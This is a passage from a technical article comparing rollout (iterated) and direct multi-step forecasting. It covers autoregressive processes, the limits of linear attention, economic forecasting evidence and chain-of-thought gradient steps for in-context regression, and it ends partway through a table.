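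The same idea works for forecasting, where the "expert" is the recorded data. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes Data as Demonstrator, which treats multi-step prediction as imitation and adds the model's own rollouts to the training set. An expert is harder to find for language, because someone has to say how a flawed text should continue.

In theoretical work from 2026, Altabaa and colleagues show how to generate some of the training data without an expert. They replace their majority vote of generators with a single generator, using about n · log(nT) additional unlabelled prompts, where n is the number of labelled chains. The result assumes a well-specified class and correct training chains, so it does not show that a model can correct its own systematic errors this way.

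Copying the expert also treats all mistakes alike, although missing a turn may matter far more than steering slightly off centre. Ross and Bagnell's *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) addresses this with AggreVaTe, a method that runs the current model up to a random step, tries an action and then lets the expert finish. The total cost from that step on measures how much the action matters, and the model learns to choose actions from which the expert could still do well.

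Reinforcement learning leaves out the expert. The model finishes the rollout itself, and training makes the actions in well-rewarded rollouts more likely. Because the model trains on the same kind of prefixes it has to continue later, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes whenever recovery leads to a higher reward. This may be why earlier errors did not mislead the thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test.

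Matching the prefixes does not by itself make a hard search easier. In the path-finding task with five arms, a model that guesses the first node earns a reward in one rollout out of five. The reward shows which first node was right, but teacher forcing already provided that information. Reinforcement learning could help more if the model is allowed to write extra tokens before the path and sometimes happens to use them to trace the route back from the goal. Those rollouts would succeed more often than guesses, so training would reinforce them. If the model never traces the route back, training has no such rollouts to reinforce.

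## When is a forecasting rollout provably no better than direct regression?

Even a perfect forecasting model makes errors in a rollout, because future noise is unpredictable. Judging a rollout fairly therefore requires knowing how accurate the best possible forecast from the same starting point could be.

For one family of series, the answer is exact. In an autoregressive process of order p, or AR(p), each value is a weighted sum of the last p values plus noise:

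xₜ₊₁ = ρ₁xₜ + ρ₂xₜ₋₁ + … + ρₚxₜ₋ₚ₊₁ + εₜ₊₁.

The coefficients ρ are constant over time, and the noise terms ε are independent with mean zero. The process is stable if the effect of each shock fades over time, which for AR(1) means a coefficient between −1 and 1. A stable series keeps returning to its mean of zero and has constant variance.

### No function of the past beats the conditional mean

Let m be the conditional mean of the value h steps ahead, given everything observed up to time n. Let g be any other forecast calculated from the same observations. Then

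E[(xₙ₊ₕ − g)²] = E[(xₙ₊ₕ − m)²] + E[(m − g)²].

We can prove this by writing the future value as m + e and expanding the square. The cross term, 2E[e(m − g)], vanishes because, given the past, m − g is fixed and e has mean zero.

The error of any forecast g is therefore the error of the best forecast plus an excess that cannot be negative. The proof assumes only finite variance. It applies whether g comes from a regression, a deep transformer or a rollout, and any random draws in a rollout add to the excess.

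### Known linear processes give a tie

Zhou and colleagues prove that rolling out the one-step Bayes predictor of an AR(p) process gives the conditional mean at every horizon. Averaging both sides of the equation for xₙ₊₂, given the past, removes the noise, leaves the observed values unchanged, and replaces xₙ₊₁ with its forecast. A rollout computes exactly this, and the same argument works for each later step.

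Suppose ρ₁ = 0.5 and ρ₂ = 0.3, and the last two values are 1 and then 2. The rollout predicts 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3, then 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.25. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

forecast of xₙ₊₂ = 0.55xₙ + 0.15xₙ₋₁,

which is also 1.25. A direct regression of xₙ₊₂ on the last two values would find the weights 0.55 and 0.15, given unlimited data. The two routes tie because repeated linear steps combine into a single linear step, and the rule never changes, so a regression can store the combined weights in advance. In the permutation problem, by contrast, every input brings a new list of instructions to combine. The tie can break when a forecaster has to estimate the coefficients or uses the wrong kind of model.

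A rollout of conditional means can also give a worse prediction than direct regression when the process is nonlinear. Suppose xₙ₊₁ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and xₙ₊₂ = xₙ₊₁². The rollout predicts 0 for xₙ₊₁ and then 0² = 0 for xₙ₊₂, but xₙ₊₂ is always 1, as a direct regression would predict. Averaging many sampled rollouts would also give 1.

### Why the best forecast fades to the mean

For an AR(1) process with coefficient 0.9, unit variance and therefore noise variance 0.19, the best forecast h steps ahead is 0.9ʰ times the last observation, and its expected squared error is 1 − 0.81ʰ. The table compares this forecast with two worse ones, one that repeats the last observation and one from a model that has learned a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 0.9.

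| Steps ahead | Best forecast if the last value is 2 | Unavoidable error | Total error when repeating the last value | Excess error with coefficient 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.76 | 0.012 |

Even the best possible forecast fades, because the last observation is less informative about values further ahead. The fading, which Zhou and colleagues call "collapse to the mean", therefore isn't necessarily the failure of chain of thought in forecasting that they present it as. Repeating the last value avoids the collapse but has a larger error than the best forecast at every horizon. From seven steps on, its error is also larger than that of always predicting zero, which is 1.

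They also write that errors compound exponentially. In this setting, that means the error of the best forecast approaches the variance of the series exponentially fast, halving the remaining gap about every 3.3 steps, but never exceeds it. This happens even when the model makes no mistakes, so it is not error amplification.

The last column shows the excess error caused by the model's own mistake, which peaks at about 0.07 after six steps and then shrinks because both forecasts approach zero. After ten steps, 0.88 of the total error of 0.94 would remain even with a perfect model. The mistake still matters at short horizons. Zhou and colleagues prove that an imperfect forecast reaches any given level of error no later than the best one does. Here, the error passes half the variance at the fourth step for the best forecast and at the third for the model with 0.8.

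With teacher forcing, a perfect model has an error of 0.19 at every step. Its rollout error at the tenth step is 4.6 times as large, so a large gap between teacher-forced and rollout error does not by itself show exposure bias. If the rollout also sampled the noise, its error would double, reaching 1.76 after ten steps.

### What one layer of linear attention computes

None of this so far depends on transformers. Zhou and colleagues' results about attention concern the one-step predictor inside the rollout. They arrange the series in sliding windows, each holding p values and the value that came next. For p = 2 and five observations, the input looks like this:

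| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Latest window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older value | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
| Newer value | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
| Next value | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | 0 |

The zero marks the slot for the forecast. The layer scores each complete window by multiplying its entries by those of the latest window and summing the products with trained weights. Linear self-attention uses these scores directly, whereas ordinary attention would first pass them through a softmax to make them positive and sum to one. The layer then multiplies each complete window by its score, adds up the results and writes a weighted sum of their entries into the forecast slot.

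Every term in the forecast is therefore a product of three observations, two from an earlier window and one from the latest. In matrix form,

forecast = bᵀGAx,

where x contains the last p values, A and b are trained weights, and G contains the averages of all products of two values in the same window. For AR(1), a simple version is

forecast = α · (average of xᵢxᵢ₊₁) · xₙ.

If the series has unit variance and coefficient 0.9, the average product approaches 0.9 as the series gets longer, so α = 1 gives the best forecast in the limit. In a short series the average might be 0.7 or 1.1, and the forecast is off by the same proportion. The layer cannot multiply xₙ by 0.9 directly, because xₙ reaches the empty slot only through G.

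### How large the gap is

Zhou and colleagues prove that this handicap never quite disappears. With a context of n values, the best one-layer model has an expected squared error at least ρᵀΔₙρ above that of the best linear regression on the last p values. The matrix Δₙ measures how much of those p values remains unexplained after the best linear fit to the cubic terms:

Δₙ = Γ − rᵀS⁻¹r.

Here Z lists the products of entries of G with entries of x, Γ is the covariance matrix of x, S is the average of ZZᵀ, and r is the average of Zxᵀ. The gap is positive for every finite n unless all the coefficients are zero.

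The main step in the proof is to show that no combination of the average products and the recent values is constant. The latest value contains noise that is independent of everything before it, so any combination that includes this value must vary. A constant combination would therefore have to leave it out. The same argument then excludes the value before it, and so on back through the series until no terms are left.

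As n grows, the averages in G vary less and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, except in degenerate cases, where it could shrink faster. For AR(1) with unit variance, the best layer's gap is about 2ρ²/n. With the right weights, the layer can turn G into the average of (xᵢ₊₁ − ρxᵢ)², which is the average squared noise, and rescale it to approximate ρ. For normal noise, the variance of this average is about 2/n times its squared mean, and no other average of products of n normal values has a smaller variance relative to its squared mean. With ρ = 0.9 and n = 100, the gap is 0.016, compared with an unavoidable error of 0.19.

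### Fifty steps by rollout

In a rollout, each forecast fills the empty slot in the input and becomes part of the data for the next forecast. Zhou and colleagues tested this on artificial AR(5) data. They generated series of 50,000 values and used 70% for training. They compared one layer of linear self-attention, which took eight values at a time as input, with an ordinary least-squares regression fitted to the same training data.

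With teacher forcing, both models followed the series over 50 steps, and the regression had the lower error. In the rollout, both models' forecasts converged to the mean, and attention failed earlier. This agrees with the theory, but the conditions put attention at a disadvantage. Eight values contain only three complete windows for an AR(5) process, so the layer computed its weights from averages of three products, while the regression used fixed weights estimated from 35,000 values.

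The experiment also does not compare a rollout with direct regression at long horizons. Both models predicted one step ahead and then fed their predictions back. A direct regression would have predicted the fiftieth value from the observed ones. On AR(5) data with this much training, its error should have been almost the same as that of the one-step regression's rollout, since both predictions would be close to the conditional mean.

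Zhou and colleagues also tested one-step accuracy on processes of order three, five and seven, giving the layer up to 200 values more than the order. Longer contexts reduced the layer's error, but it stayed above the regression's. With up to five layers and 100 values, the error levelled off at the regression's. In a separate comparison, softmax attention did slightly better than linear attention but no better than the regression.

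The proof that rollouts fade to the mean covers only linear rules with fixed, stable weights. It doesn't cover an attention layer, which recalculates its averages from data that now include its own forecasts. Suppose the ten products in a short AR(1) series average 1.1, α is 1 and the last value is 2. The forecast is 1 × 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. Feeding it back adds a product of 4.4, which raises the average to 1.4 and the next forecast to 3.08. This rollout grows instead of fading, although the limit on how well any forecast can do still applies to it.

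### A regression that already knows the coefficients

In Zhou and colleagues' theorems, both the attention layer and the regression have the best possible weights for a single process with fixed coefficients. The attention weights they construct to match the regression in the limit contain the inverse of that process's covariance matrix, so those weights suit only that process. In the experiments, they likewise trained both models on a long series from the same process the models were then used to forecast. They call their subject in-context forecasting, although that term suggests a model that has to work out the coefficients of a new series from its prompt.

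A regression that learned only from the prompt would have an excess error of its own, about (1 − ρ²)/n for AR(1) with unit variance. With 100 observations, the comparison looks like this:

| Coefficient | Unavoidable error | Excess of the best attention layer for this process | Excess of a regression fitted to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.016 | 0.0019 |

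With a coefficient of 0.5, attention predicts better than linear regression because its weights already encode information about the process that the regression has to estimate from 100 values. The theorem that attention cannot beat linear regression holds only when the regression is given the process's coefficients.

*In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder task, in which each sequence has its own coefficients and the same attention weights must work for all of them. The paper measures error as the squared distance between the prediction and the conditional mean, for the worst coefficients in the family. For a wide class of single-layer linear models, this error stays above a fixed level however long the sequence gets.

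In a one-dimensional example with noise of variance 1, the average product of neighbouring values approaches 0.67 when the coefficient is 0.5 and 4.74 when it is 0.9. A layer that multiplies this average by 0.75 recovers the coefficient of 0.5, but gives 3.55 instead of 0.9 in the second case. To correct this, it would have to divide by the average square of the series, which also depends on the coefficient, but a single linear layer can only add and multiply. If the inputs were independent draws with the same variance in every task, one layer would be enough for long prompts.

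More layers can approximate the division. To find 6/2, for example, one can start with an estimate b = 0 and repeatedly add 0.4 times the remaining error, 6 − 2b, which gives 2.4, 2.88, 2.976 and so on, approaching 3. Cole and colleagues construct a transformer whose layers carry out such steps. With a depth that grows like log T for a sequence of length T, its error falls like log(T)/T, comparable to that of least squares fitted to the prompt. They leave open whether a fixed number of layers could do as well.

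Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, use the same sliding windows, but each of their sequences comes from a different hidden system and contains measurement noise. For windows with one past value, they prove that the best single linear layer takes one gradient step, starting from zero, on the least-squares loss of the prompt. The result has the same form as the AR(1) formula above, except that α must now suit all the systems. In earlier experiments that they cite, a full GPT-2-style transformer predicting new sequences of this kind came close to the Kalman filter, which is the optimal predictor when the system is known.

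### Which models and data the proofs cover

| Result | Models | Data |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast beats the conditional mean under squared loss | All | Any series with finite variance |
| Rolling out the one-step Bayes predictor gives the conditional mean | The exact one-step predictor | AR(p) with known coefficients |
| Positive gap to regression, shrinking like 1/n | One layer of linear attention | AR(p) with fixed coefficients |
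| Gap to regression of zero or more, never larger with more layers | Any number of linear attention layers | AR(p) with fixed coefficients |

Adding layers cannot increase the best achievable error, because an extra layer can have zero weights. Zhou and colleagues do not prove that the gap stays positive with two or more layers, so a deeper model might match the regression exactly.

Zhou and colleagues extend the one-layer gap to noise that is not normally distributed, and to other series that are weighted sums of past shocks. For some of these, such as moving averages, values older than the last p also help to predict the next one. The extended theorem then shows only that attention's forecast differs from the regression's. They acknowledge that it does not show which forecast is closer to the truth.

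They have experiments but no theorem for softmax attention, which can work quite differently. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes weights with which a softmax layer finds earlier moments when the series was close to its current value and averages the values that followed. For example, if the series is now at 2, and earlier values of 1.9 and 2.1 were followed by 1.6 and 2.0, the forecast is about 1.8. This forecast is not a sum of cubic terms, and the method does not need the process to be linear.

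Complete transformers can also do more than a single attention layer. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* proves that some transformers can use gradient descent to fit an autoregressive model to the series in their input, and that Moirai, a pretrained forecasting model, can do so with any number of additional input variables. On AR(p) data, these transformers still cannot beat a regression with the true coefficients. When the coefficients are unknown or the series is nonlinear, the one-layer theorem does not show whether the transformer or the regression forecasts better.

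## Should a forecaster iterate a one-step model or fit each horizon separately?

A rollout, which economists call an iterated or plug-in forecast, fits a one-step rule and applies it repeatedly. Direct regression fits a separate rule for each horizon, such as one that predicts unemployment in six months from unemployment today. For a linear process with known coefficients, the two methods give the same forecast. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the coefficients from a limited series, and the methods then make different errors.

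### Two steps ahead with the right model

Suppose a series is AR(1) with coefficient r, and the forecaster has n observations. The best two-step forecast is r² times the last value, so both methods have to estimate r².

The rollout regresses each value on the one before and squares the resulting estimate of r. That estimate has a variance of about (1 − r²)/n, and a small error e in r changes r² by about 2re. The variance of the rollout's coefficient is therefore about

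4r²(1 − r²)/n.

Direct regression fits xₜ₊₂ = r²xₜ + (εₜ₊₂ + rεₜ₊₁). The noise in this equation has 1 + r² times the variance of a single shock. Neighbouring equations also share a shock, which adds another 2r², so the variance is about

(1 − r²)(1 + 3r²)/n.

With r = 0.5, the variance is 0.75/n for the rollout and 1.31/n for direct regression, so direct regression would need 75% more data to match the rollout. With r = 0.9, it would need only 6% more.

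Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, derive limits for linear systems in general. For an AR(1) process h steps ahead, they imply the following excess squared errors, in units of the noise variance divided by n:

- h² · r^(2h−2) for the rollout,
- 1 + 3r² + 5r⁴ + … + (2h − 1) · r^(2h−2) for direct regression.

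Because the numbers 1, 3, 5, …, 2h − 1 add up to h², replacing every power of r in the second formula with the smallest one gives the first. The rollout's excess is therefore never larger than the direct fit's.

| Steps ahead | Rollout, r = 0.5 | Direct, r = 0.5 | Rollout, r = 0.9 | Direct, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 3.24 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 2.21 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
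| 10 | 0.0004 | 2.22 | 15.0 | 31.2 |

These differences are small compared with the unavoidable error. With r = 0.9 and 100 observations, the total error ten steps ahead is about 3% higher for direct regression.

Ing (2003) proved in *Multistep Prediction in Autoregressive Processes* that the rollout has lower excess error than direct regression for any stable autoregressive process and any horizon beyond one step, given enough data. The result requires that the fitted model have at least as many lags (past values used as inputs) as the true process, and that both methods use the same number. Unneeded lags can increase the excess error far more than choosing the wrong method does. For an AR(1) process with r = 0.5, using twelve lags instead of one raises the two-step excess error from 1.00 to 14.5 for the rollout and from 1.75 to 15.5 for direct regression.

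Direct regression can beat a rollout even when the rollout's model is correct, because it sometimes needs fewer lags. Suppose each value is 0.6 times the value two steps earlier, plus noise. A two-step direct forecast needs only the latest value, while the one-step model has to estimate two coefficients, one of which is zero. The excess error is 1.00 for direct regression and 1.36 for the rollout. *Selecting Optimal Multistep Predictors for Autoregressive Processes of Unknown Order* (Ing, 2004) simulated three-step forecasts for processes where the direct method needs one lag and the rollout needs two. With coefficients of 0.9 and −0.81, direct regression had about two thirds of the rollout's excess error, but with 0.5 and −0.25 it had about 1.8 times as much.

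In such cases, the forecaster cannot use theory to choose a method in advance, because the coefficients are unknown. Ing's 2004 paper proposes comparing the squared errors each method would have made on the past data at the horizon of interest. For stationary series, this procedure eventually picks the best combination of method and lags with probability one.

### When the model leaves out a lag

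Now suppose the true process is AR(2) with coefficients 0.2 and 0.6, but the forecaster fits an AR(1) model. Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5, and values two steps apart have a correlation of 0.7. With plenty of data, the one-step regression gives a coefficient of about 0.5, and squaring it for a two-step rollout gives about 0.25. Direct regression gives about 0.7, the best coefficient for a two-step forecast from the latest value alone.

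If ρₕ is the correlation between values h steps apart, the expected squared errors as shares of the series' variance are

- 1 − ρₕ² for direct regression,
- 1 − ρₕ² + (ρₕ − ρ₁ʰ)² for the rollout.

In this example, the error is 0.51 for direct regression and 0.71 for the rollout, and more data would not close the gap. Adding the missing lag gives the correct AR(2) model, whose rollout has an error of 0.50, slightly below that of the one-lag direct regression.

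A much smaller omission is enough to favour direct regression. Let c be the coefficient of the missing second lag and r the correlation between neighbouring values. The best two-step coefficient is r² + c(1 − r²), so the rollout's bias adds c²(1 − r²)² to its error as a share of the variance. For small c, direct regression's larger estimation error adds (1 − r²)²/n. The two are equal when

c = 1/√n.

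Direct regression therefore does better when |c| is above 0.1 with 100 observations, or above 0.01 with 10,000. This threshold, 1/√n, is also roughly the standard error of an estimate of c, so direct regression can be the better choice even when the data barely show that a lag is missing.

Theorists often study misspecification of this size because bias and estimation error then stay comparable as the sample grows. Gonzalez Casasus (2026) does so for vector autoregressions, which forecast several series together. The aim is a criterion for jointly choosing the number of lags, the type of estimator and the amount of shrinkage (pulling coefficients towards a prior guess).

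Measurement noise has a similar effect to a missing lag. Suppose an AR(1) process has a coefficient of 0.9, but measurement error makes up a fifth of the variance in the recorded data. The one-step regression gives a coefficient of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and iterating it gives a two-step coefficient of 0.72² = 0.52. The best two-step coefficient is 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.65, because measurement error should reduce the coefficient once, not once per step.

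### Training a one-step model on its multi-step errors

A compromise is to keep a single one-step rule but choose its coefficients to make the rollout accurate. For an AR(1) model with coefficient b and a horizon of two, the training loss becomes

Σ [(xₜ₊₁ − b·xₜ)² + (xₜ₊₂ − b²·xₜ)²].

The model has no more parameters than before, but it can give up some one-step accuracy to improve its two-step forecast. In the AR(2) example, the best b is about 0.735 instead of 0.5, which raises the one-step error from 0.75 to 0.81 and lowers the two-step error from 0.71 to 0.54.

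Each entry in the table is the total error over both steps. The column for a correct model gives the excess error for an AR(1) process with r = 0.5, in units of the noise variance divided by n. The other column gives the error that remains with unlimited data in the AR(2) example, in units of the series' variance.

| Method | Correct model | Missing lag |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout, trained on one-step errors | 2.00 | 1.46 |
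| Rollout, trained on errors at both steps | 2.38 | 1.34 |
| Direct regression for each step | 2.75 | 1.26 |

When the model is correct, multi-step training reduces accuracy because the later targets contain more noise. It is also harder to carry out, because the loss contains powers of the coefficients up to the horizon and ordinary least squares no longer works. Somalwar and colleagues instead use gradient descent, starting from the one-step solution.

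Sometimes an iterated one-step model cannot match the direct forecast, whatever its coefficients. An AR(1) model with coefficient b has a two-step coefficient of b², which is never negative. If the best two-step coefficient is −0.6, the best AR(1) rollout therefore predicts zero, with a mean squared error of 1.00 compared with 0.64 for direct regression. Green, Day and colleagues (2025) prove in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that a model with two lags can produce any pair of two-step coefficients. The best two-lag rollout is then as good as the best direct forecast, but training on one-step errors will generally not find it if the model is misspecified.

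A forecaster can also use multi-step errors only to choose the number of lags, and fit the coefficients one step ahead. The economist Frank Schorfheide suggested this in 2005. This approach avoids the difficult optimisation and can still reveal that a model with few lags omits something that matters at longer horizons.

### Systems with hidden parts

Somalwar and colleagues show that the order in the table holds well beyond these examples. They study stable linear systems whose state, a list of numbers, evolves with random noise and possibly control inputs. The forecaster predicts the next H measurements from the latest one and any planned inputs.

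If the measurement shows the whole state, the model is correct and the excess error of each method shrinks like 1/N, where N is the number of observations. For a one-dimensional state with coefficient a and unit noise variance, N times the total excess error over H steps approaches

tr[Γ(M + cI)Γᵀ].

The matrix Γ gives the effect of each shock on later steps, I is the identity matrix, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With d inputs, c is d for the rollout and Hd for direct regression, which estimates the effect of every input on every step separately. The entries of M are a^|i−j| for direct regression and, without inputs, a^(i+j−2) for the rollout. These results are exact in the limit of large N but may not hold for a short series.

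For any such system, the one-step model has the lowest limit, followed by the one-step model with multi-step training and then direct regression. In a one-dimensional system without inputs, the differences vanish as *a* approaches 1. In larger systems, they can remain if some parts of the state still fade quickly.

The order of the methods reverses if the measurement shows only part of the state and the model treats it as complete. Direct regression can fit any coefficients, multi-step training can fit only those that come from repeating one rule, and one-step training yields one particular such rule. Because each method has fewer options than the one before, its error with unlimited data is at least as high.

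One of Somalwar and colleagues' examples shows how large the difference can get. The state has two parts that would each fade by 10% per step on their own, but the hidden part also feeds into the measured one at every step. One-step regression gives a coefficient of about 0.99, so the rollout's forecasts hardly fade. Its 20-step forecast is 0.80 times the last measurement, when the best factor is 0.37. The rollout's error is 1.05 times the series' variance, which is worse than always predicting zero, while direct regression's error is 0.86 times the variance.

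They also used the three kinds of predictor to control simulated systems. In one partly observed system with a planning horizon of 20 steps, only the controller based on direct regression kept the system stable.

### 170 American economic series

Real economies rarely follow a short autoregressive model exactly, so much of the theoretical literature favoured direct forecasts. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) tested whether direct forecasts do better on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, interest rates and prices. For most series, the forecasts start in 1979, and the models were re-estimated every month with only the data available by then.

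The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's squared error to the rollout's. Values above 1 favour the rollout.

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
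| All others (135) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

For most series, the rollout was slightly better, and its advantage grew with the horizon. We would expect this if the one-step models were nearly right and estimation error mattered more than bias. Marcellino and colleagues checked this explanation on the later half of the forecasts, for which the models had more data. As expected, direct forecasts did slightly better there relative to rollouts.

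Prices, wages and money were the exception, but only when the models used four lags. In models of several price and wage series, the influence of past values appeared to fade slowly, in some cases by only about a tenth per month, so four lags leave out a lot. Adding lags helped these series more than switching from a rollout to direct regression did. At a 12-month horizon, direct regression with four lags had 13% less error than the four-lag rollout, on average, while a rollout with twelve lags had 20% less.

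The best method overall was a rollout with the number of lags chosen using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters. On average, this rollout did at least as well as every alternative at every horizon. Forecasts from pairs of series gave similar results.

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, reach a compatible conclusion from theory and simulations. Rollouts do better with small samples and long horizons, and direct forecasts may do better when the model's dynamics are wrong.

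### Feeding back a mean

All these comparisons use linear rules, so feeding back an average forecast is safe. With a nonlinear rule f, the average of f(x) generally differs from f applied to the average of x, which is why feeding back the mean failed in the earlier example of squaring 1 or −1.

Somalwar and colleagues test a system with two quantities, p and q:

pₜ₊₁ = 0.9pₜ + noise,
qₜ₊₁ = 0.9(qₜ − pₜ²) + noise.

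Suppose the noise has variance 1, and p starts at 1 and q at 0. The one-step mean forecasts, 0.9 for p and −0.9 for q, are correct. Feeding them back into the model gives a two-step forecast for q of 0.9(−0.9 − 0.81) = −1.54. But the noise adds its variance to the average of p² after one step, making it 0.81 + 1, so the true mean of q after two steps is −2.44. The bias grows with further steps, and in the long run the rollout predicts 0 for q, while the true mean is about −47.

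Averaging many sampled rollouts removes this bias if the one-step model has the right noise distribution as well as the right mean. Averaging K sampled paths adds the variance of the outcome divided by K to the expected squared error. In the example, the added error is 6.05/K, while the rollout of means adds a squared bias of 0.81. Eight paths are therefore enough to do better, and 100 paths reduce the added error to 0.06.

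Some systems can be corrected exactly without sampling. Here, the model can predict p² as a separate quantity, whose next mean is 0.81p² + 1. The rule is then linear in p, q, p² and a constant, so it is safe again to feed predicted means back into the model. Somalwar and colleagues gave all three methods these four quantities, with 300 observations and horizons of 5 to 25 steps. The one-step rollout did best and direct regression worst. When the methods were given only noisy measurements of q, the order reversed, as in the linear theory.

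Corrections can also go wrong. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) includes models that predict the logarithm of a price's volatility. Converting the average logarithm back to volatility gives too low a value, so the forecaster has to add half the logarithm's variance first. One model in the study feeds the corrected volatility back at every step, while another corrects only the final forecast, using the one-step variance.

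Neither method is exact, even in a simple case. Suppose log volatility is AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.05, and starts at its mean of zero. The true mean volatility ten steps ahead is 1.12. Correcting at every step gives 1.18, and correcting once with the one-step variance gives 1.03. Averaging sampled paths or correcting once with the ten-step variance would give 1.12.

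Iterating a nonlinear model, unlike iterating a linear one, can also produce terms that a direct model of the same form lacks. Green and colleagues consider a one-step rule with terms in y, z and yz, where y is the last value and z is the one before it. Applying the rule twice adds terms in y² and y²z. If the true two-step relationship contains such terms, the rollout can have less bias than direct regression.

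They found this pattern with tiny neural networks on ETTm1, a standard set of measurements from an electricity transformer. Each network read 50 past values, had only two hidden units and predicted two steps ahead. Over 50 random starts, the rollout had lower average error than the direct network on both training and test data, but its errors varied more between starts. Running the same small network twice probably made up for some of its lack of capacity.

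## When do more refinement steps help, stall or do harm?

A rollout that refines an estimate can check it against the same real data at every step, which a forecasting rollout cannot do. Takanami and Pehlevan's model does this in a task called in-context linear regression. The prompt contains L examples, each with D input numbers x and an output

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D·x_D,

and the model has to name the weights w. Every prompt has its own weights, so the model cannot memorise them and has to learn a procedure for finding them.

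Suppose there are two weights and two examples. Input (1, 0) gives output 1, and input (0, 0.5) gives output 1.5. Ordinary least squares, which picks the weights that fit the examples best, finds the true weights, 1 and 3, in one step. Solving for the weights requires division (here, 1.5/0.5), so a single layer of linear self-attention cannot do it in general.

### One gradient step per pass

The layer reads one column for each example and a last column that holds the current estimate of the weights. The estimate starts at zero.

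1. For each example, it subtracts the output that the estimate predicts from the true output.
2. It multiplies each of these differences by the example's inputs and averages the results.
3. It multiplies the average by a trained matrix A and adds it to the estimate.

If A multiplies everything by the same number η, this is one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η. Other matrices allow different step sizes in different directions.

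With η = 1, the differences in the example are 1 and 1.5, and the first pass gives the estimates 0.5 and 0.375. In a chain of thought, the model writes this result into a new column and runs again.

| Passes | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.21 |
| True value | 1 | 3 |

Each pass halves the error in the first weight but removes only an eighth of the error in the second, because the inputs for the second weight are smaller. In general, the error after t passes is

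w − ŵₜ = (I − AH)ᵗ w,

where ŵₜ is the estimate, I is the identity matrix and H contains the average products of the inputs. In the example, H has 0.5 and 0.125 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With a single step size, the error in a direction shrinks only if η times the average squared input in that direction is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove.

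Overshooting can go unnoticed at first. With η = 4.2, each pass multiplies the error in the first weight by −1.1 and the error in the second by 0.475. The total squared error starts at 10 and falls to 1.9 after three passes, because the second weight improves quickly. After that, the growing error in the first weight raises the total, which is above 10 again by the thirteenth pass.

### One pass against several

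Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, prove that one gradient step is the best a single linear layer can do in one pass. They assume noiseless examples, with inputs and weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The best step size is L/(L + D + 1), and the share of the initial squared error that remains is

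(D + 1)/(L + D + 1).

With 10 weights and 20 examples, 35% of the error remains, even though least squares needs only half as many examples. The same layer can nearly recover the weights if it writes intermediate steps and the number of examples L exceeds the number of weights D by enough logarithmic factors. The number of steps required then grows only as log D.

Huang and colleagues also prove that training can find this solution. They use chain supervision with teacher forcing, where the steps are gradient descent's estimates and the last target is the true weights. They show that the accumulated error in a rollout stays small even if the rollout is longer than the training chains. This also holds for inputs with other variances, as long as η times the variance stays safely between 0 and 2. In their experiments with 10 weights and 20 examples, the loss came close to zero with 10 steps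 and kept falling as the steps increased to 40.

These results show that a rollout does better than one pass of one linear layer, which is a very restricted form of direct prediction. Unrestricted regression needs no rollout, since least squares recovers the weights exactly from D independent noiseless examples. The rollout also has no clear advantage at equal computation, because for 50 weights and 100 examples, 20 steps take roughly as many multiplications as solving the least-squares problem.

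A network can also take the steps internally. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that a trained looped transformer performs one gradient step per loop on this kind of task. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a similar effect for a task with binary outputs. Looped transformers estimated the weights more accurately with 10 loops than with 5, and more accurately still with 20.

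### Four regimes

Huang and colleagues' training results assume unlimited training prompts. Takanami and Pehlevan ask what happens when a model has seen only a limited number of tasks, each with its own weights. They train the matrix A to bring the first estimate as close as possible to the true weights, then apply it repeatedly to new tasks. Their theory uses two ratios:

- α = L/D, the number of examples in the prompt per weight,
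- τ = M/D, the number of training tasks per weight, where M is the number of tasks.

As D, L and M grow with these ratios fixed, the error at each step approaches a value that depends only on α, τ and the noise in the training outputs. The behavior of a long rollout depends on whether τ is above a critical value τ_c.

| Regime | Examples per weight | Training tasks per weight | Error over many steps |
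|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential gain | α > 1 | τ > τ_c | Falls exponentially to zero |
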